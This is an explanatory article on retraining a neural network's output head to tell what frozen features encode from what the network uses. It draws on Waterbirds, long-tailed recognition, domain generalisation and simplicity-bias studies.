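# Retraining a Network's Output Head to Tell What Its Representations Encode from What It Uses

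## What replacing and retraining an output head involves

Last-layer retraining replaces the last layer of a trained neural network with a new one and trains only that layer, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The retrained network sometimes does far better on inputs where the original failed. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used this method to raise an image classifier's accuracy on its hardest group of images from about 75% to about 93%. What such a gain proves depends on details of the procedure and on what someone means by saying that a network "has" or "uses" information. Many readers take it as proof that the earlier layers already had the needed information and the old last layer made poor use of it, since only the last layer changed.

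### The two parts of a network

An image classifier turns each image x into a list of numbers, h(x), and then turns that list into one score per class. The part that computes h(x) is the feature extractor, or backbone, and it contains nearly all of the network. The list h(x) goes by the names representation, features and hidden state. The last step is the head, or readout, and it is only a linear map:

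scores = W h(x) + b

W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class, so each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A fixed function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network used in many experiments on this question, h(x) has 2,048 entries, so a two-class head has about 4,100 adjustable numbers, while the backbone has more than 20 million.

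A language model can be split in the same place. At each position in a text, the model computes a hidden state, and its output head, a matrix called the unembedding, multiplies that state to give a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, so researchers seldom refit the whole unembedding. They usually train a small new head to predict one narrow property, such as whether a statement is true, and compare its predictions with what the model writes. Because the two heads produce different kinds of output, this comparison is less direct than it is for an image classifier.

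### Waterbirds, the standard test case

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature because it determines the true label, while the background is a spurious feature because it merely correlates with the label in the training data.

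Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give these counts (the shares are simple division):

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
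| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |

Published accounts disagree about which group has which size. Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four training counts, but in an order that would make the group of 3,498 images waterbirds on water and the group of 56 landbirds on water. This looks like a mistake, because Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land. The test set has another 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

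Ordinary training on these images is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It seeks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong the network is on one example. Small groups have little weight in this average. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, which would be zero for this classifier. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM classified every training image correctly, but on test images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

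### The procedure, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues' version, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains the last layer on data in which every group is equally represented. On Waterbirds, it works as follows.

They start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and train the whole network on the imbalanced training images by ERM. They then freeze the backbone, so its weights no longer change. A frozen backbone always gives the same features for the same image, so they run each image through it once and save its 2,048 features. Every later step uses these saved features, so a refit takes minutes even with more than a million images. They rescale each feature to mean zero and unit variance, discard W and b, and fit a new pair by logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

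The data for this fit come from the validation set, which the backbone never trained on. The smallest validation groups have 133 images, so a balanced sample takes 133 from each of the four groups, 532 in all. Kirichenko and colleagues draw ten such samples, fit a head to each and average the weights. The last step is to score the new head on test images used in neither stage.

Held-out data matter here because the original network already fits its training images perfectly, leaving hardly any mistakes for a new head to correct. The features of those images may also look tidier than those of images the network has never seen.

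### What a fresh start adds

Hill and colleagues define last-layer retraining as reinitialising the last layer and then training it. Reinitialising sets the weights to zero or to small random numbers, so nothing of the old head carries over. How much this matters depends on the method used to fit the new head.

The loss in logistic regression is convex in W and b, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights (an ℓ2 penalty) gives the loss a single minimum. An optimiser that runs to convergence reaches it whether it started from zero, random numbers or the old W, so "retraining" is a slightly misleading word for fitting a new head. DFR instead penalises the sum of absolute weights (an ℓ1 penalty), which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Convexity then guarantees only that all solutions have the same loss, though ties between different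 solutions are mostly a theoretical concern with real-valued features.

A few gradient steps from the old weights give a different answer. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is (p − y) h(x)ᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Every update therefore only adds multiples of the retraining examples' features to the rows of W. The features of 532 examples span at most 532 of the 2,048 dimensions. A head that starts from the old weights and trains without a penalty keeps those weights in the remaining 1,516 or more dimensions, however long it trains. Test images have components in those dimensions too, so the old head still affects the predictions. The resulting blend of old and new weights may suit an engineer who wants a slightly better classifier, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about the features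 alone.

Leaving out the penalty causes another problem. With fewer examples than features, a linear head can almost always separate the retraining examples perfectly, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, without ever reaching a minimum. Gradient descent slowly turns the weights towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, but in the worst case their distance from that direction shrinks only like (log log t)/(log t) after t steps. When Hill and colleagues ran unpenalised heads for ten times the usual number of steps, the heads had still not reached it. The result therefore depends on the learning rate and on when training stopped, as well as on the features. Starting from fresh weights at least ensures that any remaining influence of the starting point does not come from the old head.

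### Choices that decide what the result means

Retraining the head can test quite different things, depending most obviously on the labels. If the new head predicts the original labels, here bird type, the experiment tests whether the same features could support the original task better. If it predicts new labels, such as background type, the experiment tests whether some other property can be read from the features. People usually call the new head a linear probe in that case, though the mathematics is the same.

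The distribution of the retraining data matters at least as much. In a balanced sample, the background no longer predicts the label, so a head gains nothing by relying on it. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class in the Waterbirds validation and test sets to get steadier measurements on the rare groups. Anyone who refits a head on that validation set therefore changes both the head and the data, and a comparison with the original network cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

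The number of retraining examples limits what a fit can show. With 532 examples and 2,048 features, a linear head can almost always reproduce any labelling of the examples, even one made by coin flips. Accuracy on the retraining examples is then no evidence that the features encode the label, so the head must be tested on unseen examples. A new head may also miss a faint signal with 500 examples but pick it up with 50,000, so a claim that information is absent should state how much data was used.

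Such penalties, a form of regularisation, change the retrained head's accuracy even when the features stay fixed. Using the same features, Kirichenko and colleagues got 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with their ℓ1 penalty and 87.7% without it. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, the figures were 88.3% and 86.0%.

Then there is the question of how deep to cut. In another comparison on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained more and more of the network from scratch on the balanced validation data:

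| Part retrained from scratch | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% |
| All layers | 35.6% |

The collapse in the last row shows that a few hundred images are far too few to train a network of this size, so the frozen backbone must contribute a great deal to the good scores in the rows above. The comparison does not show how much of that contribution came from training on Waterbirds and how much from the earlier pretraining on ImageNet. Researchers can also attach the new head to a middle layer, but they then learn about a representation that the original head never received directly.

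### Where the practice came from, and three claims to keep apart

Researchers were fitting simple classifiers to features from trained networks before DFR. By 2014, computer-vision researchers were reusing features from one task in another. Linear evaluation, which scores a pretrained backbone by the accuracy of a linear classifier on its frozen features, became a routine test. In language research, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

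Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier, or probe, softmax(W hₖ + b) to the output hₖ of each layer k of an image network. They blocked the probes' gradients from reaching the network so that training the probes could not alter it. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe's error was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Researchers now do the same with language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a probe after each layer predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

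The error falls even though no layer can add information about the image. If Z is computed from Y, and Y from X, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does (the data processing inequality). The layers instead rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible a property is to one kind of classifier, not how much information is present. The layers don't have to be trained to have this effect. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

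Discussions of retraining tend to conflate three claims about the information in a network. Information is *decodable* if a specified kind of new classifier can recover it from the frozen features on unseen examples. It is *expressed* if it shows in the original model's outputs. The original model *relied on* it if removing or changing it would alter those outputs.

A loan office illustrates how the information a network encodes can differ from the information it uses. Clerks copy parts of each application onto a summary sheet, and a manager looks at the sheet and stamps it yes or no. The sheet represents the features, and the stamp represents the output.

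- The sheet includes the applicant's month of birth, which the manager never looks at. Anyone with the sheet can read it, so it is decodable, but the stamps neither show it nor depend on it.
- The clerks subtract rent from income and copy only the remainder. A higher rent would turn some approvals into refusals, so the office relies on the rent, yet nobody can recover it from the sheet or the stamp.
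- Approvals are more common in rich neighbourhoods, because incomes are higher there. The stamps express something about where people live, but a different address on the form would change no decision.

Because the old head is a linear map of the features, a linear classifier can read from the features anything it can read from the old scores. But information that is decodable from the features may not be expressed in the old scores, and neither decodability nor expression implies that the network relies on that information.

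Retraining a head tests what can be decoded from a network's features. Belinkov calls the disconnect between the new classifier and the original model a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the two separately, so the original model may not use the information the new classifier finds. On Waterbirds, a high score from the new head means that bird type can be decoded from the features of unseen images. The old head's lower score measures how well its own outputs expressed bird type. Testing whether the original network relied on the background requires keeping the bird, swapping the background and checking whether that network's answer changes.

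## The view that the features are sound and the head is at fault

When a new head on frozen features does much better than the old one, the simplest explanation is that the features were good and the old head weighted them badly. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers studying rare classes, spurious correlations and data from unfamiliar sources came to this view. They disputed a common assumption that a network that fails on unusual inputs has learned the wrong features and needs different training end to end.

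### Rare classes

The earliest work of this kind concerned long-tailed recognition, where a few classes have many training images and most have few. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked whether methods for such data improve the features or only shift the boundaries between classes. One of their datasets, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each, and its test images are spread evenly across the classes.

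They first trained the backbone and head together with ordinary sampling, which gives every image the same chance of selection. They then froze the backbone, gave the head fresh random weights and trained it briefly on the same images with class-balanced sampling, which picks a class at random and then an image from that class. They called this classifier retraining, or cRT. For comparison, they also balanced the sampling gradually during joint training, and fine-tuned the whole network in place of the head alone. The accuracies, in per cent, are for a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50:

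| Training | Over 100 images per class | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Joint, gradually balanced sampling | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| New head only (cRT) | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Accuracy on the rarest classes more than tripled while the features stayed fixed, and letting the backbone change as well made the result worse. Kang and colleagues also varied the sampling used to train the backbone and found that ordinary sampling gave the best features overall. They concluded that data imbalance might not be a problem for learning features.

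They also found that classes with more training images had longer rows of weights wⱼ in the jointly trained head. A longer row produces larger scores for its class. Dividing each row by ‖wⱼ‖^τ, where ‖wⱼ‖ is its length and τ is a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the long rows most and leaves every row's direction unchanged. Without retraining, this correction brought overall accuracy to 49.4%, almost the same as cRT, so the old head's fault on this dataset was largely the scale of its rows.

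The gain came with a drop in accuracy on the common classes, from 65.9% to 61.5%. The same happened on Places-LT, a dataset of scenes, where cRT raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 8.2% to 24.9% and lowered it on the most common from 45.7% to 42.0%. Even with the new head, a large gap remained between rare and common classes. The features may be worse for the rare classes, or those classes may have too few images to fit their rows of the head. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

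### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues took up the same question for spurious correlations. Before retraining any heads, they checked how ordinary networks perform when the spurious feature is missing. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

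| Training images | Tested on ordinary images | Tested on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the third row's training set, the background predicts every label, so a network could fit the data without using the bird. On ordinary test images, the network did worse than chance on its worst group, but when the background was removed, it came within 1.5 points of a network trained on images of birds alone.

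Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making background type the label and bird type the spurious feature. When the two were 100% correlated, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. In both versions of the task, the network could classify the labeled feature well when the other was absent.

In one respect, these tests are stronger evidence than a retraining result because they use the original head. A new head can show only that bird type is decodable, whereas the original network's outputs expressed bird type once the background was removed. This suggests that the background had been outweighing the bird in the scores. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the scores for a whole image were close to the sum of the scores for the bird and the background separately.

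The last row of the table, however, is a reason for caution. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained on standard Waterbirds. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower worst-group accuracy even when the network has learned no shortcut.

### Fitting a better head

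DFR puts the idea to practical use. On each balanced sample of m held-out examples, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new head by minimising

(1/m) Σ ℓ(W h(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ Σ |Wⱼₖ|

The second term is the ℓ1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. To choose λ, they split the validation data in half, fit a head on one half for each of seven values of λ, and keep the value that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the head with that value on all the validation data.

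A single balanced sample leaves out most examples of the large groups, so averaging the ten fitted heads uses more of them. Since the heads are linear, averaging their weights gives the same scores as averaging their outputs. On CelebA, the hair-colour dataset, averaging three fits raised worst-group accuracy to 88.6%, from 85% with one fit.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with ERM and with Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed alongside Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimise the loss of its worst group rather than the average loss. Two of the four datasets are text, with BERT, an early language model, as the backbone. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such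 as women or Muslims correlate with toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with mean accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

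A refitted linear map does about as well here as a method that retrains everything. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs them only for the validation set. The comparison isn't quite even, because DFR fits its head to validation data that Group DRO uses only for tuning, and the balance of those data may account for part of the gain. Mean accuracy also falls, because it weights the groups by their proportions in the training set, where the spurious feature helps. The evidence is weaker for text than for images. On MultiNLI, DFR gained 8.8 points but remained 3 points behind Group DRO.

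A variant of the experiment gives more direct evidence that the features are sound. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the data used to train the backbone, leaving no mismatched backgrounds in Waterbirds and no blond men in CelebA. The resulting networks had worst-group accuracies of 31.9% and 21.7%. Fitting new heads to balanced samples of the training images that included the missing groups raised these to 89.9% and 89.0%. On CivilComments, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 8.4% to 66.5%. A backbone can therefore encode the core feature well even when its training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, although this failed on Dominoes, a set of composite images, when the spurious feature was perfectly predictive and much simpler than the core one.

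The old head's score was also a poor measure of the features. One Waterbirds network trained with unfavourable settings scored 24.1% in its worst group, far below the usual 74.9%, but reached 88.0% after DFR.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Benchmarks like Waterbirds are designed to make spurious features obvious, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on two known weaknesses of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

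To test reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. The network's old head scored 1,000 classes and couldn't serve as the baseline, so they fitted a new baseline head to the original photographs and a DFR head to photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds. The baseline scored 92% on objects against black but 86% on objects with swapped backgrounds. With the baseline head, 87.5% of images kept their predicted class when the background changed, compared with 92.4% with the DFR head. The baseline's answers matched the background's class rather than the object's 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the DFR head. Some of those matches would happen by chance, but on these figures retraining the head modestly reduced reliance on the background.

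The results for texture set a clearer limit. Geirhos and colleagues had shown in 2018 that ImageNet networks mostly follow texture when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of such images on which the network follows shape. To raise it, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads to stylised ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which an image-processing method has replaced the natural textures. In the table, the last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of images with noise, blur and other corruptions:

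| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| New head, stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| New head, ordinary and stylised images | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network, ordinary and stylised images | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

When trained on stylised images alone, the new head raised shape bias only about a fifth as much as training a whole network from scratch did, and ImageNet accuracy fell by almost 11 points. The head had about 1.2 million training images, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the gap. More probably, the original features lack much of the shape information that the other network uses, or hold it in a form that a linear head cannot extract. When the training data mixed stylised and ordinary images, the new head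 came much closer to the fully trained network on shape bias but was still 5 points behind on corrupted images. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that anyone who wants the highest shape bias should retrain the whole network.

They draw one argument for their view from this part of the work. Geirhos and colleagues had also trained a network on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. It transferred to another task better than the standard ResNet-50 did, which suggests better shape features, yet its shape bias was only 20.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that shape bias depends heavily on the last layer, which can give texture more weight even when the backbone encodes shape well.

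### Whether robust training gives better features

Group DRO adjusts both the backbone and the head, so its advantage over ERM could come from either. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects by giving every network the same kind of new head. If Group DRO produces better features, its advantage should remain after the heads are replaced.

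Group DRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds disappeared once both networks had new heads. ERM networks scored 68.8% and Group DRO networks 90.6% before DFR, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison on the other three benchmarks, and also on satellite photographs and chest X-rays. Missing group labels ruled out Group DRO on the X-rays, so there they compared ERM with a simpler reweighting method. No specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new heads. DFR also failed to improve the best Group DRO networks, apparently because their heads were already close to optimal. The exception was the satellite data, where the validation and test images came from later years than the training images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO works mainly by producing a better last layer.

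They found something similar for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. Stopping training early also improved the original networks' scores in many cases, but it made little difference once they had new heads.

Architecture and pretraining had much larger effects on the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the other two image datasets. On all of these datasets except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with ordinary accuracy. On the X-rays, DFR often brought no improvement, possibly because the old heads already weighted the features well.

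However, equal features are not necessarily good. The best worst-group accuracy on the satellite images was 50.6%, a record at the time, but the model still classified only about half the images correctly in the region of the world where it did worst.

Pretraining also complicates the claim that ERM "learns" the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted DFR heads to ResNet-50 backbones with different histories and obtained these worst-group accuracies:

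| Backbone trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The target dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the target dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the recovered score was available before the backbone had trained on any Waterbirds image. With a stronger network, a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k, Izmailov and colleagues got 94.0% before training the backbone on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. This is unsurprising, because ImageNet-22k includes many of the same bird types as classes. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. CelebA gives better evidence of feature learning, because a backbone trained from random weights on CelebA alone still supported a score of 85.0%. A cautious reading is that ERM learned the core feature on CelebA, while on Waterbirds it mostly preserved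 and refined what pretraining had supplied.

### Unfamiliar domains

In domain generalisation, researchers train a network on several kinds of data, called domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on one absent from training, such as sketches. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) asked whether failures in the new domain come mainly from the features or from the head.

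They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains by ERM and froze it. They then fitted a new linear head to data from all the domains, including the test domain. They called this "cheating" because a real user would have no labelled data from the test domain, though they fitted and scored the head on different images. The new head improved on the best existing methods by about 10–15%. As an ideal for comparison, they also trained the entire network on data from all the domains, so that the features could adapt to the test domain too. This seldom did much better than changing only the head, although the gap was around 5% on a few domains.

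Rosenfeld and colleagues also controlled for pretraining. If a large pretrained network has so many features that some linear head will fit any task, a cheating head should do just as well on the pretrained features without fine-tuning. It did worse, so ERM on the training domains must have improved the features in a way that carried over to the unseen domain.

The cheating head proves that a good head exists for these features, but Rosenfeld and colleagues regard finding one without data from the test domain as the main remaining problem. Their method, which gives the paper its name, rescales each domain's frozen features to a common mean and spread, then fits one head to all of them. Without cheating, it did at least as well as earlier methods.

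Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, give a more formal way to divide the blame. They define four error rates for a trained network:

- e₀ is its error on the training domains.
- e₁ is the lowest error on the test domains that any head could achieve with the network's features.
- e₂ is the error on the test domains of the one head that does best on training and test domains together.
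- e₃ is the network's actual error on the test domains.

Suppose e₁ is 4%, e₂ is 7% and e₃ is 30%. A single head could classify all the domains with 7% error on the new ones, so the other 23 points of e₃ come from the head that training produced. If e₁ were 25% instead, the features would be at fault, because no new head of the same kind could reduce the error much. In the intermediate case, e₁ is low but e₂ is high. The features then separate the classes within each domain but arrange them inconsistently across domains, so no single head works well for all of them. The error of Rosenfeld and colleagues' cheating head, which is fitted to training and test domains together, in effect estimates e₂.

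Galstyan and colleagues' results support a milder version of the view. The largest source of error varied with the training method, the dataset, the strength of regularisation and the length of training. On Camelyon-17, a set of medical tissue images, methods meant to make the features the same across domains made them worse on unseen domains, so the features were at fault there. But freezing the features and changing only the head improved generalisation significantly, even with the most basic algorithms.

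### What its holders infer

A new linear head classifies unseen examples from the difficult groups well. On this view, the frozen features must therefore encode the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can read. The old head received the same features, so its failure on those groups must come from how it weighted them. Kirichenko and colleagues locate the problem "in the weights assigned to these features", while granting that the features could be better. Izmailov and colleagues also claim that ERM's features are about as good as those from training methods designed to avoid spurious features.

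Rosenfeld and colleagues more tentatively conjecture that ERM's features "may be 'good enough'" for many applications, and note that features can suffice for a task without corresponding to anything meaningful. On Waterbirds, these researchers all hold that the original networks encoded the bird but relied heavily on the background. None of them claims that the original networks relied mainly on the core feature.

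The claim about what the features encode is well supported for the image benchmarks. Saying that the old head is "at fault" needs qualification, because even if a better head exists, the original training data may provide no reason to prefer it. In the version of Waterbirds where background and bird type are 100% correlated, a head that used only the background would classify every training image correctly.

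Later work has mostly upheld the practical side of the view. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues in which DFR had the best average performance among many robustness methods on benchmarks where the spurious features were unknown. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) finds that retraining the head still recovers accuracy on rare classes after the backbone has trained with a loss that already allows for class frequencies. The paper also cautions, citing work from 2021, that retraining a head can change how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

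In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted heads to the features of a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds. A head fitted to the standard Waterbirds training images had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Heads fitted to a similar number of images with balanced backgrounds averaged 82.9%, so the same features could support a much better classifier.

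They then tried to achieve this by deleting the features that responded mainly to the background. Keeping only the 100 features most focused on the bird raised worst-group accuracy to just 67.7%, because many features mixed bird and background. They did better with a linear transformation, trained with group labels, that gathered the information about the label into a separate set of new features. A head fitted to that set reached 78.7%, and further pruning raised this to 81.7%. In this network, then, "reweighting" must mean combining features so that the background largely cancels out, not simply turning the background features down.

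## The view that the features are often at fault too

Most of the large gains from new heads came on benchmarks that favour recovery, where the backbones usually started from ImageNet weights and a few training images usually broke the spurious correlation. In some experiments that remove one or both of these advantages, training leaves the core feature so faint, or so tangled with other features, that no new linear head recovers it fully. Researchers who stress these results accept that heads can be badly weighted, but say that the features are often at fault too, in which case refitting the head fixes only part of the problem.

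### Which features survive training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built an image dataset, Trifeature, in which they controlled every feature. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They drew 100 versions of each combination, varying position and rotation, for 100,000 images in total.

They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks (AlexNet is an older design that ends in several fully connected layers) to classify one feature, such as shape. They then froze each network and fitted linear classifiers to its upper layers to predict shape, colour and texture in turn. The features were uncorrelated in the images used here, so a classifier could not score well on shape by reading colour. They also ran the test on networks with random weights to see what was decodable before training.

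A linear classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and it could read shape and texture well above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes. Colour was the most decodable feature, then shape, then texture. In a second dataset, where small copies of one letter form the shape of a larger one, classifiers on the same untrained layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training a network on one feature made that feature more decodable, unless it was already at the ceiling. The other features became less decodable but stayed above chance.

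Hermann and Lampinen then paired each shape with a colour, so that every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, and either feature alone gave the right label. Colour stayed almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape became less decodable in two of the upper layers than it had been before training. When they paired shape with texture, shape was more decodable, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, too, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, which was also the order before training.

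So a network can lose part of a feature that perfectly predicts its training labels, leaving a new head with less of that feature to use than a random network would provide. A few exceptions to the perfect match seem to make a difference, though. When one feature determined the label and a second matched it 90% of the time, the networks encoded the second slightly better than before training. At lower match rates, training generally left the second feature unchanged or made it less decodable.

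### When an easy feature crowds out a better one

Hermann and Lampinen switched from images to strings of 32 bits to find out what happens when the easier feature is also the less reliable one. The first 16 bits carry an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carry a hard feature, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about the XOR, and no single linear layer can compute it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time in every run, while the easy one matched it between 50% and 100%, depending on the run.

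They trained a five-layer network on 256 of these strings and measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature was uninformative, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network shifted towards it too early. When the easy feature's match rate was 80%, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, whose match rate was 90%.

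A linear classifier on the last hidden layer could recover the easy feature fairly well, even from networks trained on data where that feature didn't predict the label. It could recover the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it. The hard feature was an XOR, which a linear classifier might be too weak to find, so Hermann and Lampinen also fitted nonlinear decoders, with a hidden layer of 64 units, to 2,048 examples. Accuracy on the hard feature still fell steeply as the easy feature became more predictive. The nonlinear decoders did only a little better than linear ones fitted to the same examples.

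Another of their measurements suggests a reason. Single input bits remained about 80% decodable whether or not they were useful to the network. Suppose a decoder reads each of two bits with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent. It gets their XOR right when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Modest losses in accuracy on simple features can therefore add up to a large loss on a complex feature computed from them.

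"Suppression" is a slightly misleading word for this result, because the easy feature kept these networks from learning to represent the hard one rather than erasing it. Hermann and Lampinen traced the course of training and found that the easy feature was about 75% decodable at the start, while the hard one was at chance. A common explanation, called gradient starvation, is that the gradient shrinks as predictions approach the correct answers, so once the easy feature accounts for most examples, little gradient is left for learning anything harder. The small training set may have made the effect stronger, because a network can memorise the exceptions among 256 examples instead of learning the rule that explains them.

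### Extreme simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim about reliance in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They reported that networks can rely on the simplest predictive feature alone and ignore all the others, which they called extreme simplicity bias.

They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. With a linear feature, one class lies above zero and the other below, so one piece is enough. With a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate over five separate intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces. One of their datasets has 50 dimensions, with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each of the 50 features determines the label by itself. In another dataset, each image stacks two pictures, either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten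 1 above a truck.

Shah and colleagues tested which features the networks relied on by shuffling a feature's values across the test examples, which broke its link with the label but left everything else intact. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' AUC, a measure of how well their scores separate the classes, to 0.5, no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features together left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the scores.

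The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that a classifier using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time, and the networks still relied on it, although the slab features allowed 100% accuracy. Combining several networks did not reliably solve the problem, nor did adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause errors. Shah and colleagues also proved that networks with one hidden layer have this bias on a simplified version of their data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined and analyzed the bias more rigorously for such networks.

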